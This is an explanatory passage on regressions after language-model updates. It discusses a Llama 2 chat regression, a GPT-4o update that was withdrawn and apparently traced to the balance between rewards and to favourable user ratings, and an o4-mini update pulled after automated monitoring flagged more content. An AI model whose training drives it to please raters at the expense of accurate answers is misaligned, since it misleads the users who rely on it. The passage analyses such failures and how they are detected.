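Meta reported this regression among five versions of Llama 2's chat model, and OpenAI withdrew one GPT-4o update after releasing five major ones in about a year. Both cases are known because something went wrong and the developer chose to explain it, so these counts are not a reliable estimate of how often updates go wrong. Smaller losses may escape notice, and developers may fix others without announcing them.

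Developers don't always explain what caused a regression, even when they announce that they have reversed an update. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve answer length, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI did not explain what in the training had caused the increase.

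The Llama 2 and GPT-4o cases show that a model can regress even when its developer keeps old preference pairs or sees favourable user ratings. They are weak evidence about retraining a reward model on successive datasets, because Meta's regression probably came from its choice of training answers and OpenAI's from the balance between rewards. Estimating how often updates cause regressions would require results from the same tests for every update, including those that caused none.
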